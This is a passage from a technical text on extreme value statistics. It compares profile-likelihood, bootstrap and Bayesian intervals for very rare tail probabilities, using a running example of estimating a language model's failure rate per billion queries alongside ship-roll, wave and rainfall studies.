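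The lower limit is 0. A curve with a shape of −0.07 and a scale of 1.07 ends at the failure level, so it gives failures a probability of zero, and its log-likelihood is only about 0.2 below the maximum. The drop is no larger for any smaller candidate probability, such as one in 10^12 or one in 10^30, so the profile is nearly flat down to zero, and even a 60% interval would include zero.

At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, the interval of 0 to 9 per million ranges from no failures to about 23,000 a day. If the developer knew the shape was 0, the upper limit would be 24 per billion. Having to estimate the shape makes the limit almost 400 times higher.

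The upper limit is still much more useful than the 3/n bound. That bound puts the whole 5% error on one side, so the fair comparison is with a one-sided profile limit, which uses a cutoff of 1.35 instead of 1.92. This limit is about 4.4 per million, which is nearly 70 times lower than the 3/n bound of 3 in 10,000 but 4,400 times higher than the estimate.

Glotzer and colleagues describe a shortcut that also avoids the worst faults of the delta method. It assumes that the errors in the scale and the shape are jointly normal, but uses the exact formula for p instead of a linear approximation. In the running example this gives a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of roughly 3 per million. The profile limit is higher because the likelihood for the shape is lopsided. With 100 exceedances, the likelihood interval for the shape runs from about −0.16 to 0.25, while the normal approximation gives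 −0.20 to 0.20.

### Uncertainty in the exceedance rate

The calculation above treats the share k/n = 1 in 100 as known, but it is an estimate of φ, the probability that a query exceeds the threshold. With 100 exceedances among 10,000 queries, an exact binomial interval for φ runs from 0.81% to 1.21%.

To account for uncertainty in φ, the analyst adds the binomial log-likelihood, k ln φ + (n − k) ln(1 − φ), to ℓ and also maximizes over φ in step 4. In the running example this raises the upper limit by less than 1%. Raising φ enough to change p noticeably greatly reduces the log-likelihood, while a tiny change in the shape has the same effect on p with a much smaller reduction.

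For their direct intervals for p, Glotzer and colleagues use a cruder method: they compute separate 95% intervals for φ and for the probability of going on to pass x, then multiply the lower limits together and the upper limits together. This raises the upper limit by a factor of 1.2, to about 11 per million. The method overstates the uncertainty because both estimates would rarely be at their upper limits in the same sample. Belzile and Davison keep φ fixed in their worked example. When extrapolating over long distances, any of these methods is adequate.

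### The flat side of a return-level profile

The profile for the return level in the running example has its maximum at 16.1. The 95% interval runs from about 7 to about 180. To the right of the estimate, the log-likelihood falls very slowly:

| Candidate level exceeded once in a billion queries | Drop in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 16.1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 180 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 |

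The cause is the exponent in the return-level formula. At d = 10^7, raising the shape by 0.01 raises d^γ by 17%, so a moderate change in the shape multiplies the level many times. The log-likelihood falls roughly with the square of the change in the shape, and therefore only with the square of the change in the logarithm of the level. A 99% interval, which has a cutoff of 3.32, would extend to about 600.

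This flatness makes the limits hard to find numerically. Software usually computes the profile on a grid of candidate values and looks for where it crosses the cutoff. In the running example, a grid that stopped at 100 would contain no upper limit. Extending the grid on a log scale solves the problem when a limit exists. In their simulations, Belzile and Davison discarded the widest and narrowest 10% of intervals before averaging the widths, because some limits were far outside the range where they had computed the profile.

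For some quantities, the profile interval may have no finite upper limit. Belzile and Davison estimated the maximum human lifespan from records of Italians who lived to at least 105, using a fit with a negative shape parameter. With a threshold of 106.5 years, the estimate was 138 years and the profile interval ran from 125 to 300. As the candidate maximum lifespan grows, the best-fitting curve approaches an exponential tail, and the profile levels off at the log-likelihood of the exponential fit. If that level is within 1.92 of the maximum log-likelihood, the interval extends to infinity.

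### Coverage in simulations

Three simulation studies compare how often these intervals contain the true value. The studies differ mainly in how far they extrapolate. One measure of this is np, the expected number of target events in the sample, which is 0.00001 in the running example.

| Study | Data used for the fit | Expected target events in the sample | Coverage, symmetric 95% intervals | Coverage, profile 95% intervals |
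|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolívar, Díaz-Francés and colleagues (2010), in *Profile Likelihood Intervals for Quantiles in Extreme Value Distributions* | 25, 50 or 100 block maxima | 0.25 to 1 | 69% to 92% | 89% to 95% |
| Belzile and Davison | 20 or 60 exceedances among 1,800 | 0.2 | 74% to 82% | 93% to 98% |
| Glotzer and colleagues | 50 or 100 exceedances | 0.00005 to 0.01 | not given | 92% to 96% |

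The row for Belzile and Davison covers return levels for data from a generalized Pareto distribution. The row for Glotzer and colleagues covers profile intervals they computed for return levels and then converted into intervals for p.

Bolívar and colleagues worked with block maxima, the highest values in successive blocks of data, such as years. Their limiting distribution has a location, a scale and the same shape γ as the generalized Pareto. For each combination of sample size and shape, with shapes from −0.5 to 0.5, they drew 10,000 samples and computed intervals for the levels that one maximum in 20 and one in 100 exceeds. The table gives the results for one in 100. A sample of 25 maxima would need to be only four times larger to contain one such exceedance on average, so the extrapolation is slight.

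Even so, the symmetric intervals often missed the true level, almost always by being too low. With 25 maxima and a true shape of 0, the symmetric intervals were entirely below the true level in 1,748 of 10,000 cases and entirely above it in none. The profile intervals were below it in 405 cases and above it in 153. An engineer who relied on the symmetric intervals would therefore underestimate the hazard about one time in six, while expecting the interval to miss in either direction only one time in twenty.

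Bolívar and colleagues also tested choosing the model by the sign of the fitted shape, so that a negative estimate leads to a family with a finite upper end. Profile intervals from the chosen family were usually shorter. But with 25 maxima and a true shape of 0.2, their coverage of the one-in-100 level dropped from 94% to 84%. In most of the failures, the fitted shape was negative, so the interval allowed only bounded tails although the true tail was heavy. A developer who gets a fitted shape of −0.05 and reports an interval that allows only bounded tails would make the same mistake.

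Belzile and Davison drew 1,800 observations and fitted a tail distribution to the highest 20, 40 or 60. From this they estimated the median and mean of the highest of 9,000 observations, and the return level that one observation in 9,000 exceeds, for which d is between 100 and 300. They computed symmetric intervals on the log scale, which should have helped with the lopsidedness, but with 60 exceedances and an exponential tail the upper limit was too low in 19.5% of samples instead of the intended 2.5%. They advise against ever using symmetric intervals for these quantities.

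Profile intervals did much better overall, but their errors were also uneven. In the same case, the upper limit was too low in 5% of samples and the lower limit was too high in 1.5%. Two-sided coverage was 93.5%, close to the nominal 95%, even though the upper limit was too low twice as often as it should have been. A one-sided 95% upper limit, the kind that matters most for a failure rate, was too low in 9% of samples instead of 5%.

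The reason is bias in the fitted shape. When Belzile and Davison fitted generalized Pareto distributions to samples of 20 to 50, the errors in the shape were skewed towards negative values, so the fitted tail was usually too light. The scale estimate tends to be too high, which partly compensates, but levels extrapolated far into the tail are still too low. With block maxima, the shape estimate depended much less on sample size, and profile intervals had good coverage without correction.

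Glotzer and colleagues went much further into the tail to estimate the probability that a ship rolls past a dangerous angle. They tested their methods on samples of 50 or 100 drawn directly from a generalized Pareto distribution. The targets were levels passed by one exceedance in 10^4, 10^5 or 10^6. The hardest has d = 10^6, a tenth of its value in the running example. Profile intervals for the return level, converted into intervals for p, covered the true probability 92% to 96% of the time. Each figure comes from 500 samples, so it has a standard error of about one percentage point.

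This is the best evidence that the method can work when extrapolating six orders of magnitude, but only for a tail that follows the fitted model exactly. In simulations with 2,000 observations from other distributions and an automatically chosen threshold, d was between about 6,000 and 100,000. Coverage was 89% to 95%, and was lowest for a distribution with a finite upper endpoint.

They also applied the profile method directly to p instead of the return level, and coverage at a shape of −0.1 was only 72% to 81%. In theory the two methods are equivalent, because fixing the level and varying p leads to the same equation for the scale as fixing p and varying the level. They suspect that the direct method fails because a probability cannot be negative. With a shape of −0.1, many fitted tails end before the target, so the estimate of p is exactly zero, and a search over positive values of p can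 miss that part of the likelihood. The return-level method can reach zero without special treatment. It rules out a small p only when the lower limit for the corresponding return level is above the target, so if that limit never exceeds the target, however small p becomes, the lower limit for p is zero. An analyst who uses the direct method should check that the program includes zero as a candidate value.

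### A check against simulated ships

Glotzer and colleagues also tested their intervals on a more realistic system. A computer model of ship motion generated 115,000 hours of rolling in heavy seas, in which 30 peaks passed 60 degrees. This gave them a nearly direct measurement of the true rate, about one such peak every 3,800 hours. They then took 100 records of 100 hours each, fitted the tail of each record separately, and counted how many of the intervals contained that rate.

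A record had about 96 exceedances on average, so d was about 3,700. The return-level profile intervals contained the true rate in 96 of the 100 records, and their upper limits were on average 1.4 decades above it. For a different heading and a target of 35 degrees, coverage was 89%. The paper describes an upper limit one decade too high as acceptable in practice, but it also reports conditions where the excess was two or three decades. In the running example, the upper limit is almost four decades above the estimate.

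They tried to narrow the intervals by using a physical limit. A ship's pitch, its fore-and-aft rocking, cannot exceed about 15 to 20 degrees for the hull they studied. Once the upper end of the tail is fixed at a known value, the scale determines the shape and only one parameter remains. This reduced the uncertainty substantially. The risk score in the running example has no such limit, and assuming one below 16.1 would mean assuming that failures are impossible.

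### Corrections for few exceedances

The cutoff of 1.92 is exact only in the limit of large samples. Higher-order likelihood methods keep the profile likelihood but correct the comparison with the limit. They start from the signed root of the drop in log-likelihood,

R(ψ) = ± √(2[ℓ_max − ℓ_p(ψ)]),

where ψ is the candidate value, ℓ_p is the profile log-likelihood, and the sign is positive if the estimate is above the candidate. The ordinary profile interval contains every ψ for which R is between −1.96 and 1.96. The corrected version uses the same limits for

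R*(ψ) = R(ψ) + (1/R(ψ)) · ln(Q(ψ)/R(ψ)).

Q is a second measure of the distance between the candidate and the estimate. Belzile and Davison compute it from the tangent exponential model, which approximates the distribution of the data near the observed sample by an exponential family, a class of distributions that allows very accurate inference. Q also accounts for the analyst having to estimate the remaining parameter. When R and Q agree, the correction is zero. With the correction, the error of the normal approximation shrinks as n^(−3/2) instead of n^(−1/2), where n here is the number of observations in the fit.

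With 60 exceedances and an exponential tail, the correction reduced how often the upper limit was too low from 5% to 2% of samples, against a target of 2.5%. The one-sided 95% limit failed 4.5% of the time instead of 9%. The corrected interval is wider, by a factor of about 1.25 with 60 exceedances and between 1.75 and 2 with 20. With 20 exceedances, the corrected intervals were too far to the right, so the upper limit was almost never too low and the lower limit was too high somewhat more often than it should have been. Belzile and Davison recommend the method when the sample has more than about 50 exceedances.

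In Belzile and Davison's data examples, the correction moves the interval for the 50-year rainfall from 109–247 mm to 120–261 mm, and raises the upper limit for the human lifespan at the 106.5-year threshold from 300 to 597 years. When the candidate is close to the estimate, R and Q are both close to zero and their ratio becomes numerically unstable, so Belzile and Davison discard the unstable values and fit a smooth curve through the others.

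In *Fixed-k Asymptotic Inference About Tail Properties* (2017), Ulrich Müller and Yulong Wang hold k, the number of highest observations used, fixed as the sample size n grows. The generalized Pareto approximation then has to hold only for those k observations, and uncertainty about the shape remains even in the limit. In the usual theory, k grows with n, so the shape is eventually known exactly.

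The method subtracts the lowest of the k highest observations from the others and divides by the distance between the highest and the lowest. This removes the location and scale, so by a known result the joint distribution of these values depends, in the limit, only on the shape. Müller and Wang search numerically for an interval that covers the target at least 95% of the time for every shape in a chosen range and has a small average length. In their simulations, the intervals had excellent coverage in small samples. They also applied the intervals to data on hurricanes in the mainland United States.

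Fixed-k intervals address the quality of the approximation but add no information about the tail. The top 100 scores in the running example are compatible with shapes from about −0.16 to 0.25, and the corresponding levels for a one-in-a-billion query run from about 7 to 180. Any interval that covers the truth across those shapes has to be about that wide. The developer also chooses the range of shapes to allow. Allowing only shapes up to 0.1 would give a much lower upper limit, but because of that restriction rather than the scores.

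## Bootstrap intervals

The cutoff in a profile likelihood interval comes from large-sample theory, which may not hold with 100 exceedances. The bootstrap uses simulation instead. The analyst generates many artificial samples, refits the tail to each, and uses the spread of the estimates to approximate how much the estimate would vary across new evaluation sets.

### The procedure

For the tail probability p at a failure level x, the steps are:

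1. Draw n scores at random from the n original scores, putting each one back after it is drawn. The new sample repeats some scores and omits others.
2. Take the k highest scores of the new sample. This gives a new threshold u*.
3. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the new exceedances. Call the results σ* and γ*.
4. Extrapolate again: p* = (k/n) · (1 + γ*(x − u*)/σ*)^(−1/γ*), or zero if the refitted tail ends before x.
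5. Repeat many times, and compute the interval from the quantiles of the p* values.

This procedure is the nonparametric bootstrap. The parametric bootstrap differs only in the first step, where the analyst simulates new data from the fitted curve instead of drawing from the observed scores. In the running example, the analyst draws 100 values from an exponential distribution with a scale of 1.

The number of repetitions is chosen by trial and error. R Documentation's *Confidence Intervals*, the manual page for a widely used extreme-value package, suggests starting with about 100 and increasing the number until the results stop changing much. Caires (2007), in *Extreme wave statistics*, a study for the Dutch government, compared 200, 1,000 and 5,000 repetitions and found that coverage hardly changed. More repetitions reduce only the simulation noise, because the information about the tail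 still comes from the same k exceedances.

### Percentile, basic and studentized intervals

Three common methods turn the p* values into an interval. In the formulas below, p*(0.025) and p*(0.975) are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the p* values.

- The percentile interval runs from p*(0.025) to p*(0.975).
- The basic interval assumes that p* differs from p̂ as p̂ differs from the true p. On the log scale, it runs from p̂²/p*(0.975) to p̂²/p*(0.025).
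- The studentized interval also allows the standard error to vary between samples. For each replicate, the analyst computes t* = (ln p* − ln p̂)/s*, where s* is the standard error of ln p* estimated from that replicate. With s the standard error from the original data, the interval runs from p̂ · exp(−s · t*(0.975)) to p̂ · exp(−s · t*(0.025)).

If the developer in the running example knows that the shape is 0, the parametric versions need no simulation, because the refitted scale is the original scale times a chi-squared variable with 200 degrees of freedom, divided by 200. The table compares the results with the exact interval.

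| Interval, shape known to be 0 | Lower limit, per billion | Upper limit, per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.025 | 16 |
| Basic, log scale | 0.064 | 40 |
| Studentized, log scale | 0.037 | 20 |
| Exact | 0.037 | 20 |

The studentized interval matches the exact one because t* has the same distribution whatever the true scale is. The percentile interval is slightly too low at both ends, and the basic interval is too high at both ends. At seven decades of extrapolation, the choice between them changes the upper limit by a factor of 2.5.

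### Why statisticians doubted the bootstrap for extremes

A nonparametric resample never contains a value above the highest observed score, but the analyst wants to know how often the true distribution produces such values.

The bootstrap fails most clearly for the sample maximum. A resample of n observations includes the largest one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, so the resampled maximum equals the observed maximum with that probability, which stays near 63% even for large n. The maximum of a new sample from a continuous distribution would almost never equal the old one. In 1981, Bickel and Freedman proved that the bootstrap is inconsistent when the sample maximum is used to estimate a distribution's upper endpoint, so the bootstrap distribution does not approach the true sampling distribution as n grows.

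de Haan and Zhou (2021), in *Bootstrapping Extreme Value Estimators*, describe the more general difficulty. Extreme value theory assumes that the tail approaches one of a few limiting forms. The empirical distribution, from which the resamples come, does not satisfy that assumption even when the true distribution does. It is a finite list of values with nothing beyond the last.

Drawing fewer than n observations in each resample is generally a valid alternative, but Litvinova and Silvapulle note that it does not appear to perform well in finite samples. Their work and that of de Haan and Zhou showed that the ordinary bootstrap, with resamples of size n, also works provided that the tail estimate uses many exceedances.

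### Why refitting can still work

The fitted shape depends on all k exceedances, and the highest has limited influence when k is large. In the running example, the highest score is about 5.2 above the threshold. About 37% of resamples leave it out, 37% include it once and 18% include it twice. Leaving it out lowers the fitted shape by about 0.04, and including it twice raises the shape by about the same amount. Each change is less than half of the shape's standard error of 0.1, so the highest score isn't the main source of variation in the fitted shape across resamples.

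But the extrapolation magnifies this change. With the scale held fixed, a shape of 0.04 gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, while a shape of −0.04 gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

De Haan and Zhou's proof separates the sources of error. For a standard estimator of the shape, the error in the original sample is approximately

√k(γ̂ − γ) ≈ N + b,

where N is random noise and b is the bias from fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to a tail that only approaches one. Resampling adds a second noise term, N*, which is independent of the original sample:

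√k(γ* − γ) ≈ N + N* + b.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves √k(γ* − γ̂) ≈ N*. Because N* has the same distribution as N, the scatter of the refitted shapes around γ̂ matches the random error in γ̂. The bias b cancels, so the bootstrap does not reproduce it and is consistent only if b shrinks to zero. Otherwise, the bootstrap still estimates the variance correctly, but the interval is in the wrong place.

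They recommend resampling the whole data set and selecting the exceedances again, as in the steps above, because resampling only the selected exceedances does not seem to randomize the data enough. The same procedure fails for block maxima because the original estimate depends on which observations happened to fall into the same block, and the resamples do not reproduce that source of error correctly. The variance of the resampled estimates is still usable for block maxima.

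De Haan and Zhou illustrated the difference with simulated power-law data, using samples of 10,000 observations with 1,000 exceedances and a true shape of 0.2. They compared the errors of 100 bootstrap estimates of the shape from one sample with those of estimates from 100 separate samples. For exceedances over a threshold, a standard test found no significant difference between the two sets of errors (p-value 0.58). For block maxima, the p-value was virtually zero. Their samples were the same size as in the running example but had ten times as many exceedances, and they did not test estimates of a distant tail probability.

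### The conditions for a tail probability

Litvinova and Silvapulle proved the corresponding result for return levels and tail probabilities. For the tail probability, they showed that the bootstrap distribution of

(√k / w*) · (p*/p̂ − 1)

approaches the true distribution of (√k/w) · (p̂/p − 1). Here w is the sensitivity w_γ(d) evaluated at the fitted values, and w* is the same quantity computed from the resample.

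The theorem requires the same conditions as the ordinary normal approximation, including that w/√k goes to zero. In the running example that ratio is 13, so the bootstrap is no more justified than the normal approximation for extrapolating seven orders of magnitude.

For return levels, the logarithm of np, the expected number of target events in the sample, must instead be small in absolute value compared with √k. The running example fails this condition, because np is 0.00001, so its logarithm is −11.5, while √k is 10.

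The tail-probability theorem also limits how slowly the distribution can approach its generalized Pareto limit. It allows very slow convergence only when the shape is negative. This excludes the normal distribution, which has a shape of 0 and converges more slowly than any power of the sample size ratio n/k. Litvinova and Silvapulle include the normal distribution in their simulations, but their theorem doesn't cover those results. A developer usually can't tell from the scores whether the convergence condition holds.

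### The running example when the shape is estimated

When the developer estimates the shape, the errors in the refitted shape and scale are roughly normal, so the shortcut that Glotzer and colleagues describe also approximates the distribution of p* without the simulation.

| Share of replicates at or below the value | Value of p*, per billion |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 100 |
| 90% | 800 |
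| 97.5% | 3,000 |

In about one in four replicates, the tail ends before the failure level, so p* is exactly zero. The percentile interval therefore runs from 0 to about 3 per million. It is as lopsided as the profile interval, but its upper limit is a third as high. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, that limit corresponds to about 8,000 failures a day.

The actual simulation would probably give an even lower limit. Maximum likelihood estimates of the shape from 100 exceedances are too low on average, by about 0.03 when the true shape is 0. Including this bias raises the share of zeros to more than a third and lowers the upper limit to about 2 per million.

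The other two versions fail on the log scale. The basic interval divides by p*(0.025), which is zero, so its upper limit is infinite. The studentized interval needs the logarithm and standard error of each p*, and neither exists when p* = 0. Dropping those replicates would hide the problem, because they are the samples in which the tail looks shortest. The studentized method, which was exact when the shape was known, therefore gives no usable interval here.

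The percentile interval always exists, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose the true probability is one in a billion, but the sample happens to give a shape estimate of −0.2 and a scale estimate of 1.2. A shape estimate this low occurs in about one sample in 40. The fitted tail ends 6 units above the threshold, and most resamples give similar tails. The interval's upper limit is then less than a thousandth of the true probability. Resampling shows how much the estimate would vary if the fitted tail were correct, so when the fitted tail is much too short, the interval is much too low.

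### Simulations near the edge of the sample

Litvinova and Silvapulle simulated samples of 200 and 1,000 observations from nine distributions:

- Heavy tails: Student's t with 2, 4 and 8 degrees of freedom, and Fréchet distributions with shapes of 1 and 0.5.
- Light tails: an exponential and a normal distribution.
- Tails with an upper limit: two beta distributions.

The comparison used 1,000 resamples per sample and a range of values of k. The percentile interval had better coverage than the other bootstrap versions, so it was compared with the normal-approximation interval. Its coverage was reasonably close to 95% for every distribution and in most cases better than that of the normal approximation. The advantage was larger for lighter tails, and the two methods had similar coverage for the Fréchet distributions. The two intervals were about equally long.

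The expected number of target events, np, ranged from 0.5 to 5 in the samples of 200 and from 0.25 to 1 in the samples of 1,000. At np = 5, a sample contains five target events on average, so no extrapolation is needed. Even at np = 0.25, about 22% of samples contain a target event, compared with about 1 in 100,000 in the running example. Good coverage at the edge of the sample is little evidence of good coverage in the running example, because over short distances a moderate error in the shape barely changes the estimate and refitted tails rarely end before the target.

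The worked example is also near the edge of the data. It uses the Danish fire data to estimate the probability that a loss exceeds 300 million kroner. No loss in the data was that large, but three exceeded 100 million. If the tail index is 1.5, the expected number above 300 million is 3 × 3^(−1.5), or about 0.6, so a somewhat larger data set would probably include such a loss.

One study computed percentile and normal-approximation intervals for every fifth value of k from 20 to 300. The two were close, though the bootstrap intervals varied slightly less with k and the normal ones were slightly shorter on average. The study considers the bootstrap more reliable here because its coverage was better in the simulations. The comparison was similar for losses above 100 million.

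### Simulations further into the tail

Caires tested longer extrapolations, estimating the wave height exceeded once in 10,000 years from samples of 50 to 250 peaks. The samples were simulated from a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to measurements off the Dutch coast. If there is at least one storm peak a year above the threshold, d is at least 10,000. The table gives the coverage of 95% percentile intervals.

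| Method of fitting the curve | Nonparametric bootstrap | Parametric bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 80% to 89% | 75% to 88% |
| Probability-weighted moments | 92% to 95% | 94% to 95% |

When the maximum likelihood intervals missed the true value, they almost always fell below it. With 100 peaks and 1,000 resamples, the upper limit of the nonparametric interval was too low in 16% of samples, against an intended 2.5%. Profile intervals did better, with coverage of 87% to 93%.

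Kyselý, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, suggests that the parametric bootstrap may be better for small, skewed samples when a suitable model is available, as it usually is for heavy rainfall. Caires's results do not show this advantage for maximum likelihood, even though the simulated data came from the same family as the fitted model. Simulating from the fitted curve gives values beyond the observed maximum, but if the fitted tail is too light, the simulated tail is too light as well.

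According to Caires, Nader Tajvidi found that none of several bootstrap methods gave satisfactory intervals for small samples from a generalized Pareto distribution. Stuart Coles and Emil Simiu reported that resamples tend to have shorter tails than the true distribution. They proposed shifting all the refitted parameters by the same amount so that their average equals the original estimate. In Caires's simulations, this correction raised the coverage of the nonparametric maximum likelihood intervals to between 84% and 91%.

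Changing the method of fitting helped more. The method of probability-weighted moments uses two averages of the exceedances: the ordinary average, I₁, and an average I₂ that weights each exceedance by its rank divided by k, counting from the highest. The estimated shape is

γ̂ = (I₁ − 4I₂)/(I₁ − 2I₂).

For an exponential tail with a scale of 1, I₁ is 1 and I₂ is 1/4, so the formula gives γ = 0. The highest exceedances have the smallest weights in I₂. The variance formula that de Haan and Zhou cite gives a standard error of about 1.15/√k at γ = 0, compared with 1/√k for maximum likelihood. Some of the gain in coverage therefore comes from wider intervals. With 100 peaks, the average width was about 2.0 times the true level, and 1.6 times for maximum likelihood. Caires recommends this method with the shifted percentile interval for Dutch wave data.

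Glotzer and colleagues simulated the longest extrapolations, with d from 10^4 to 10^6. Besides the profile method, they tested a bootstrap with 500 replicates on the same generalized Pareto data. The table shows the coverage of the bootstrap's 95% intervals for p.

| True shape | 50 exceedances | 100 exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 66% to 74% | 66% to 75% |
| 0.1 | 67% to 76% | 81% to 87% |
| 0.3 | 83% to 88% | 87% to 92% |
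| 0.6 | 88% to 90% | 91% to 93% |

Coverage was worst for the shapes closest to the running example. Glotzer and colleagues suspect that the limit at zero is the cause, as with the direct profile method. The developer's target is ten times further out than any in the table, so a nominal 95% bootstrap interval could easily miss the true probability one time in five.

In the more realistic test on simulated ships, the bootstrap intervals covered the true rate of extreme rolling in 92 of 100 records at one heading and 76 at another, compared with 96 and 89 for the return-level profile method. At the first heading, the bootstrap's upper limits averaged 1.15 decades above the true rate, compared with 1.40 for the profile method, so its intervals were shorter but covered the true rate less often. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) likewise warn in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that the bootstrap's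 upper limit for an extreme quantile might not be conservative enough compared with profile likelihood.

### Simulating from the candidate instead of the estimate

The test-inversion bootstrap instead avoids relying on the fitted tail. For each candidate value of p, the analyst simulates samples from a curve with that probability at the failure level, usually the best-fitting one from the profile likelihood. The analyst then refits the tail to each sample and counts how often the new estimate is at or below the original estimate. The upper limit is the candidate at which this happens in 2.5% of the samples.

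In the running example, the best-fitting curve with a failure probability of 10 per million has a shape of 0.25 and a scale of 0.87. Under the normal approximation, between 2% and 3% of samples from this curve would give an estimate of one in a billion or less. The upper limit is therefore about 10 per million, which is close to the profile limit and at least three times the percentile limit.

The difference arises because the shape estimate varies more when the true tail is heavier. Its standard error is 0.125 at a shape of 0.25, compared with 0.1 at a shape of 0. Heavy-tailed distributions can therefore produce exponential-looking samples more often than the scatter around the exponential fit suggests.

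The method requires a separate simulation for each candidate, but refitting a two-parameter curve to 100 numbers takes little computation, and the developer does not need to run the language model again. The method still assumes that the generalized Pareto distribution holds up to the failure level. The simulated samples also depend on the curve chosen for each candidate, since many combinations of shape and scale give the same failure probability.

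## Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

Profile likelihood and the bootstrap estimate the shape γ from the exceedances alone, and 100 exceedances are compatible with shapes from about −0.16 to 0.25. A Bayesian analysis adds a prior on the shape, which can narrow that range. In the running example, different plausible priors applied to the same 100 scores give upper limits for p from 3 to 15,000 per billion.

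### From the prior to the interval

The analyst starts with a prior density for the scale and the shape, usually of the form π(γ)/σ. This form treats the two parameters as independent and spreads the prior evenly over ln σ, so the units of the score do not affect the result. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the exceedances y₁, ..., y_k gives the posterior density, up to a constant:

π(γ) · σ^(−(k+1)) · Π (1 + γy_i/σ)^(−(1+1/γ)).

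It is zero for any curve that ends below the highest observed score. Its percentiles have no simple formula, so software usually samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each pair (σ, γ) in proportion to its posterior density. The interval for p then takes three steps:

1. Draw many pairs (σ, γ) from the posterior.
2. For each pair, compute p from the tail formula, or set p to zero if the curve ends before the failure level.
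3. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these values.

For a return level, step 2 uses the return-level formula instead. As with profile likelihood, the interval cannot include impossible values. The analyst can also draw the share of queries above the threshold from its own posterior, but this hardly changes the interval when extrapolating seven orders of magnitude.

If the developer knows that the shape is 0, the credible interval runs from 0.037 to 20 per billion, the same as the exact confidence interval. The prior matters in the running example because the developer does not know the shape.

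### Default priors that fail

Analysts who do not want to add information often use a prior derived from a formal rule. Many of these priors are improper, meaning their total mass is infinite. This is harmless if the posterior has finite total mass. Otherwise, the posterior is not a probability distribution, and its percentiles are meaningless. *Posterior propriety in Bayesian extreme value analyses using reference priors* (Northrop and Attalides, 2015) shows which common priors avoid this problem.

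| Prior | π(γ) for exceedances | Exceedances that guarantee a proper posterior | Block maxima that guarantee a proper posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | constant | 3 | 4 |
| Jeffreys | 1/((1+γ)√(1+2γ)), for γ > −1/2 | 1 | no number is enough |
| Maximal data information | e^(−γ) | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Maximal data information, cut off at γ = −1 | e^(−γ), for γ ≥ −1 | 1 | 2 |

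The failure for exceedances happens at very negative shapes γ. After integrating over the scale, the likelihood of k exceedances falls off roughly as |γ|^(−(k−1)) when |γ| is large. The maximal data information prior grows as e^|γ| in the negative direction, which eventually outgrows any power, so the integral of the likelihood times the prior diverges. With a uniform prior, the integral is finite when k − 1 > 1, so three exceedances are enough.

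This problem is hard to notice in practice. With 100 exceedances, the posterior density under the maximal data information prior falls as the shape decreases to roughly −99 and only then starts to rise. A simulation that starts near zero would never get there, so its output would look normal. Northrop and Attalides warn about this and suggest that informative samples may explain why earlier analyses with the same prior gave sensible results.

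Their remedy is to cut the prior off at a shape parameter of −1. Below that value, the generalized Pareto density rises towards its upper limit, which is implausible for a tail. If an improper prior fails, replacing it with a very wide normal prior does not solve the problem, because the answer then depends on the arbitrary width.

In the running example, the three usable default priors give similar upper limits: about 15 per million for the uniform prior, 12 for the maximal data information prior cut off at −1, and 10 for the Jeffreys prior. The profile likelihood limit was 9.

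### Informative priors in the running example

The table compares the uniform prior with four more restrictive ones. Values are approximate and in failures per billion queries. The plug-in estimate, which puts the best-fitting shape and scale into the tail formula, is 1 per billion in every case.

| Prior on the shape | Average of p over the posterior | Upper limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
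| Uniform | 1,600 | 15,000 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 240 | 2,000 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.05 | 50 | 400 |
| Fixed at 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Uniform over negative shapes only | 0.4 | 3 |

With the uniform prior, the upper limit depends on how well the scores rule out heavy tails, which they do poorly. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, 15,000 failures per billion is about 39,000 failures a day. The lower limit is zero because about one draw in six is a curve that ends before the failure level.

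A prior concentrated near zero lowers the limit by making heavy tails implausible before the test. The variance of the shape estimate is about 1/k when the shape is 0, so a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.05 carries as much information about the shape as 400 exceedances, and the evaluation set has only 100. If the true shape and its sample estimate were both 0.2, this prior would still pull the center of the posterior down to about 0.03.

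The last row applies if the score has a known ceiling. The risk score in the running example has none, but a harmfulness rating from 0 to 100 would. A distribution with a ceiling cannot have a positive shape, so the developer might exclude positive shapes. The upper limit for p is then lower than with the shape fixed at 0, because the posterior contains only curves with lighter tails than the exponential. About 40% of the posterior is on curves that end before the failure level.

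Knowing where the ceiling is helps even more, as it did for the pitch of a ship. If the ceiling is 25 units above the threshold, the shape must equal −σ/25. The plug-in estimate then falls to about 2 in 10^13 and the upper limit to about 2 in 10^11.

These numbers rely on the generalized Pareto distribution being accurate at the threshold the developer chose. A ceiling on the scores rules out a positive shape only in the limit as the threshold approaches the ceiling. Scores could follow a heavy tail over most of the range and drop off just before the ceiling. If the failure level is in the heavy part, excluding positive shapes makes the upper limit much too low.

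The choice of prior matters less over short extrapolations. For a level exceeded once in 100,000 queries, three decades past the threshold, the upper limit is 16 times the estimate under the uniform prior and 3.6 times the estimate with the shape fixed at 0. The two limits differ by a factor of about 4, compared with about 750 at seven decades.

### Averaging p over the posterior

The average of p over the posterior is called the posterior predictive probability. It is the probability that the next random query fails, given the scores and the prior, and it accounts for the developer's uncertainty about the shape and the scale.

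With the uniform prior, the posterior mean of the tail probability p is 1,600 times the plug-in estimate. Because p varies over many orders of magnitude across the posterior, its mean depends almost entirely on the largest values. Shape parameters above 0.2 have about 9% of the posterior probability but contribute more than three quarters of the mean. Only about one posterior draw in six gives a value of p above the mean, and the median is about 20 per billion. The mean therefore depends on how much weight the prior gives to the heaviest tails consistent with the scores.

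The posterior average of p is the right number to use when harm is proportional to the number of failures, as it is for a developer who budgets for human review of each failure or an insurer who pays for each one. The expected number of failures in N queries is exactly N times this average, whatever the shape of the posterior. For a billion queries, the uniform prior gives 1,600 expected failures, compared with 1 from the plug-in estimate.

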